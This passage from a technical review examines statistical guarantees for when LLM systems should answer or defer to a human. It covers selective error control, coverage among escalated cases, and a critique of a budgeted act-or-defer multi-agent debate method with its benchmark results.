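Qwen2.5-3B was more accurate overall than LLaMA-3.1-8B but could answer fewer than half as many questions at the 5% error target. Its uncertainty scores evidently separated right answers from wrong ones less well. On TriviaQA, which has free-form answers, the seven models answered between 52% and nearly 100% of questions at a 10% target, with error rates of 8.6% to 9.2%. Those rates depend on automatic labeling, in which any answer sufficiently similar to the reference counts as correct.

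With Vicuna-13b, the error exceeded the 5% target on average, and only 14 of the 100 splits yielded a usable cut-off. The guarantee permits this because it counts finding no cut-off as a success. When very few samples yield a cut-off, those that do may have passed the test by chance. A user whose cut-off barely passes should therefore check it on new labelled cases.

The experiments also depart from the proof, which uses a fixed list of K cut-offs and allows each bound a failure probability of δ/K. In the experiments, Dong and Shinnou try every calibration score as a cut-off and allow each bound a failure probability of δ. They justify this with fixed-sequence testing, which starts at the strictest cut-off and stops at the first failure. But their published algorithm continues past failures and keeps the last cut-off that passes, so the theorem doesn't cover the results in the table. Stopping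 at the first failure wouldn't work from the strictest cut-off either. With one accepted answer and δ = 0.05, the upper bound on the error rate is at least 95%, so the procedure would stop immediately for any target below that.

### Coverage among selected cases

A person who reviews escalated cases needs lists that contain the true answer often enough among those cases. If a fixed rule escalates every case with a top probability below 0.95, the user can apply it to the calibration data and set the threshold for the lists using only the scores of the escalated cases. The rank argument applies because the escalated group has its own threshold. If the rule escalates 100 of 1,000 calibration cases, a 95% target is feasible, and realised coverage varies by about 2 percentage points between samples.

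Selection rules that compare cases with one another need more care. Suppose reviewers take the 100 lowest-confidence cases from each day's 1,000, and the user wants 95% coverage among those 100.

1. Take one of the selected cases.
2. Swap it with a calibration case and check whether that calibration case would rank among the day's 100 least confident.
3. Repeat this for every calibration case and keep those that would.
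4. Set the threshold from the scores of the cases kept in step 3.

The selected case is exchangeable with the cases that would have been selected in its place, which restores the guarantee. If the selection also depends on the calibration answers, the user has to repeat the swaps for each candidate answer.

*Confidence on the Focal* (2024) sets out a range of such guarantees. The broadest guarantee is conditional only on the rule selecting this case. Narrower ones are also conditional on how many cases the rule selects, or on which ones. Angelopoulos and colleagues cover the topic in their textbook under the name "selective coverage".

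This approach is less suited to deciding when to act. A user could select the one-answer sets and recalibrate on them, but the new threshold would change the sets. For the most confident answers in the reliability table, reaching 90% coverage within the group would require including options with probabilities of 0.02 or less, which would add options to many of the one-answer sets. The recalibrated sets would have the right coverage, but the system could no longer act on all of them.

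### Certifying a case from its neighbours

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds*, try to certify the reliability of each automated answer and allow the system to stop early. Three models, the same ones used in the main debate test, debate for four rounds. After each round, the method reduces the debate to a state u, which consists of the top pooled probability and its lead over the runner-up.

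The method estimates q(u), the probability that the top answer is right given this state, from the k calibration cases with the most similar states in the same round. It then subtracts two corrections:

L = (share of the k neighbours that were right) − b − √(ln(T·m/δ) / (2k)).

Here T is the number of rounds and m is the number of neighbourhood sizes the method tries. The method computes L for k = 128, 256 and 512 and keeps the highest value.

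The bias correction b allows for the neighbours' states being similar but not identical. The researchers set aside 20% of the calibration data and fit a smooth curve that predicts correctness from the state. For a given neighbourhood radius, b is the largest difference between the curve's values at any two of the set-aside cases within that radius of each other.

The last term allows for chance in a sample of k neighbours. With δ = 0.03, four rounds, three neighbourhood sizes and 512 neighbours, it is

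√(ln(4 × 3 / 0.03) / (2 × 512)) = √(5.99 / 1,024) ≈ 0.0765.

Even if all 512 neighbours were right and b were zero, the method would certify at most about 92% reliability. The ceiling is 89% with 256 neighbours and 85% with 128. Certifying the 98% the company needs would take about 7,500 neighbours, all of them right. Much of the shortfall comes from using a Hoeffding bound. A Clopper–Pearson calculation for 512 correct neighbours gives 98.8%. Wang and colleagues mention a sharper bound but use Hoeffding's for simplicity, because they expect the sharper one to bring only a modest gain.

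The system acts in the first round where L reaches 1 − α. In this method, α is the permitted chance of error given the state, not the miss rate of a prediction set. It is one part of a budget for the wrong-action rate:

β = δ + α + ε_act.

1. All the lower bounds hold together with probability at least 1 − δ. Failures of the bounds therefore add at most δ to the wrong-action rate.
2. When the bounds hold and the system acts, q(u) is at least 1 − α.
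3. The full debate may contain warning signs that the two numbers leave out. The method assumes that these lower the probability of a right answer by at most ε_act.

The wrong-action rate is therefore at most β if the assumptions hold. The error rate among the cases the system acts on is at most α + ε_act + δ/P(act), a bound that is weaker when the system rarely acts. In the experiments, δ = 0.03 and ε_act = 0.02, so the system never acts when the budget is below about 12.7%.

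### Two assumptions and their checks

Unlike split conformal prediction, this guarantee needs assumptions about how correctness depends on the state. One is local smoothness, which requires the average probability of being right within a neighbourhood to differ from q(u) by no more than b. Wang and colleagues test this by doubling b, which reduces the share of cases the system acts on by only 1 to 3 percentage points, and they take this as a sign that b is already large enough. The test shows that the results aren't sensitive to b, but the true variation could still be larger than b. They also concede that nothing guarantees a large enough b in a finite sample.

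The assumption about lost information is harder to defend. The system reaches the last round only on cases where it couldn't act earlier, but a case's neighbours in that round include easy questions on which it would have acted at once. The state doesn't record this difference. In the earlier debate test, one-answer sets that first appeared in round 2 were right less often than those from round 0, which suggests that a debate's history matters.

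Wang and colleagues check for lost information by predicting correctness from four numbers instead of two. Where the system acts, the two sets of predictions differ by at most 0.021, close to the allowance of 0.02. But the added numbers are the entropy and the runner-up's probability, which equals the top probability minus the lead, and the researchers call them mostly redundant. Neither shows who changed their mind or when, so the check could hardly detect the problem.

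If either assumption can fail, the bound on the wrong-action rate increases by the probability that the assumption fails. The researchers therefore describe their checks as attempts to refute the assumptions, not as proof of them.

### Results on six benchmarks

The tests used six benchmarks, including BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks) and MuSR (multistep reasoning problems). Half of each benchmark was used for calibration, and the results are averages over ten random splits.

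| Benchmark | Questions | Error after the last round | Budget β | Acted on | Accuracy when acting | Budget used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LogiQA | 8,678 | 24% | 31% | 28% | 88.9% | 10% |
| MMLU-Pro | 8,312 | 16% | 38% | 71% | 93.9% | 12% |
| ARC | 2,590 | 5% | 22% | 76% | 97.1% | 11% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 2,395 | 8% | 33% | 84% | 96.4% | 9% |
| MuSR | 756 | 34% | 76% | 9% | 70.3% | 4% |
| GPQA | 546 | 28% | 77% | 53% | 82.5% | 12% |

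The last column is the wrong-action rate divided by the budget β. Its low values are weak evidence of safety, because even a system that acted on everything after the last round would stay within every budget. Wang and colleagues also chose each budget to maximise automation while keeping the wrong-action rate on part of the training data to at most 10% of β, so the test results mostly reflect that choice.

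The paper treats GPQA and MuSR as stress tests and says the method defers on them instead of automating unreliably. On MuSR, the method acted in only two of the ten splits, but on GPQA it acted on more than half of the questions and got 17.5% of those wrong. With a budget of 77%, α is 0.72, so the system needs to certify only a 28% chance of being right.

Fixed budgets give a clearer picture. Each cell shows the share of cases acted on, then the accuracy.

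| Budget | MMLU-Pro | BIG-Bench Hard | ARC | LogiQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 30%, 98.0% | 75%, 98.5% | none | none |
| 20% | 49%, 96.8% | 80%, 97.5% | 74%, 96.9% | none |
| 30% | 64%, 95.2% | 84%, 96.7% | 97%, 96.1% | 22%, 89.5% |

The system escalated every GPQA and MuSR question at all three budgets. The wrong-action rate stayed far below the budget, reaching only 0.6% on MMLU-Pro with a budget of 15%. The method can be much too cautious. On ARC, acting on every question would cause about 5% wrong actions, but the system took no actions even with a budget three times as large. The method also needs a lot of calibration data. On MMLU-Pro with a 15% budget, cutting the searchable calibration cases from 5,319 to 1,329 reduced automation from 27% to 0.1%.

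Budgets that depend on a task's difficulty can also lead a system to act on the wrong tasks. When the researchers recomputed the budget for each MMLU-Pro domain, law received 80% and mathematics 14%. The system then acted on 74% of law questions with 73% accuracy and escalated every mathematics question, although the models were much better at mathematics.

The nine baselines were conformal risk control, three other methods with cut-offs tuned to the budget, two reduced versions of the new method and three simple rules. On the four largest benchmarks, conformal risk control and the three other tuned methods acted on at least 97% of cases and used 18% to 82% of the budget. This is reasonable, because the budgets were large enough to allow acting on every case. Without its bias correction, the new method acted on every GPQA and MuSR question, so the correction accounts for much of its abstention.

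Wang and colleagues then tuned two of the baselines on the training data to automate the same share of cases as their method. On those four benchmarks, a plain cut-off on the top pooled probability came within 0.4 percentage points of the method's accuracy. A trained classifier ranged from 0.3 points less accurate than the method to 1.6 points more accurate. The researchers conclude that their method is useful because it turns a declared budget into a rule before deployment, not because it selects better answers. CIC with a fixed list of cut-offs also sets its rule in advance, to limit the error among the cases it acts on, and it doesn't require local smoothness or a limit on lost information.
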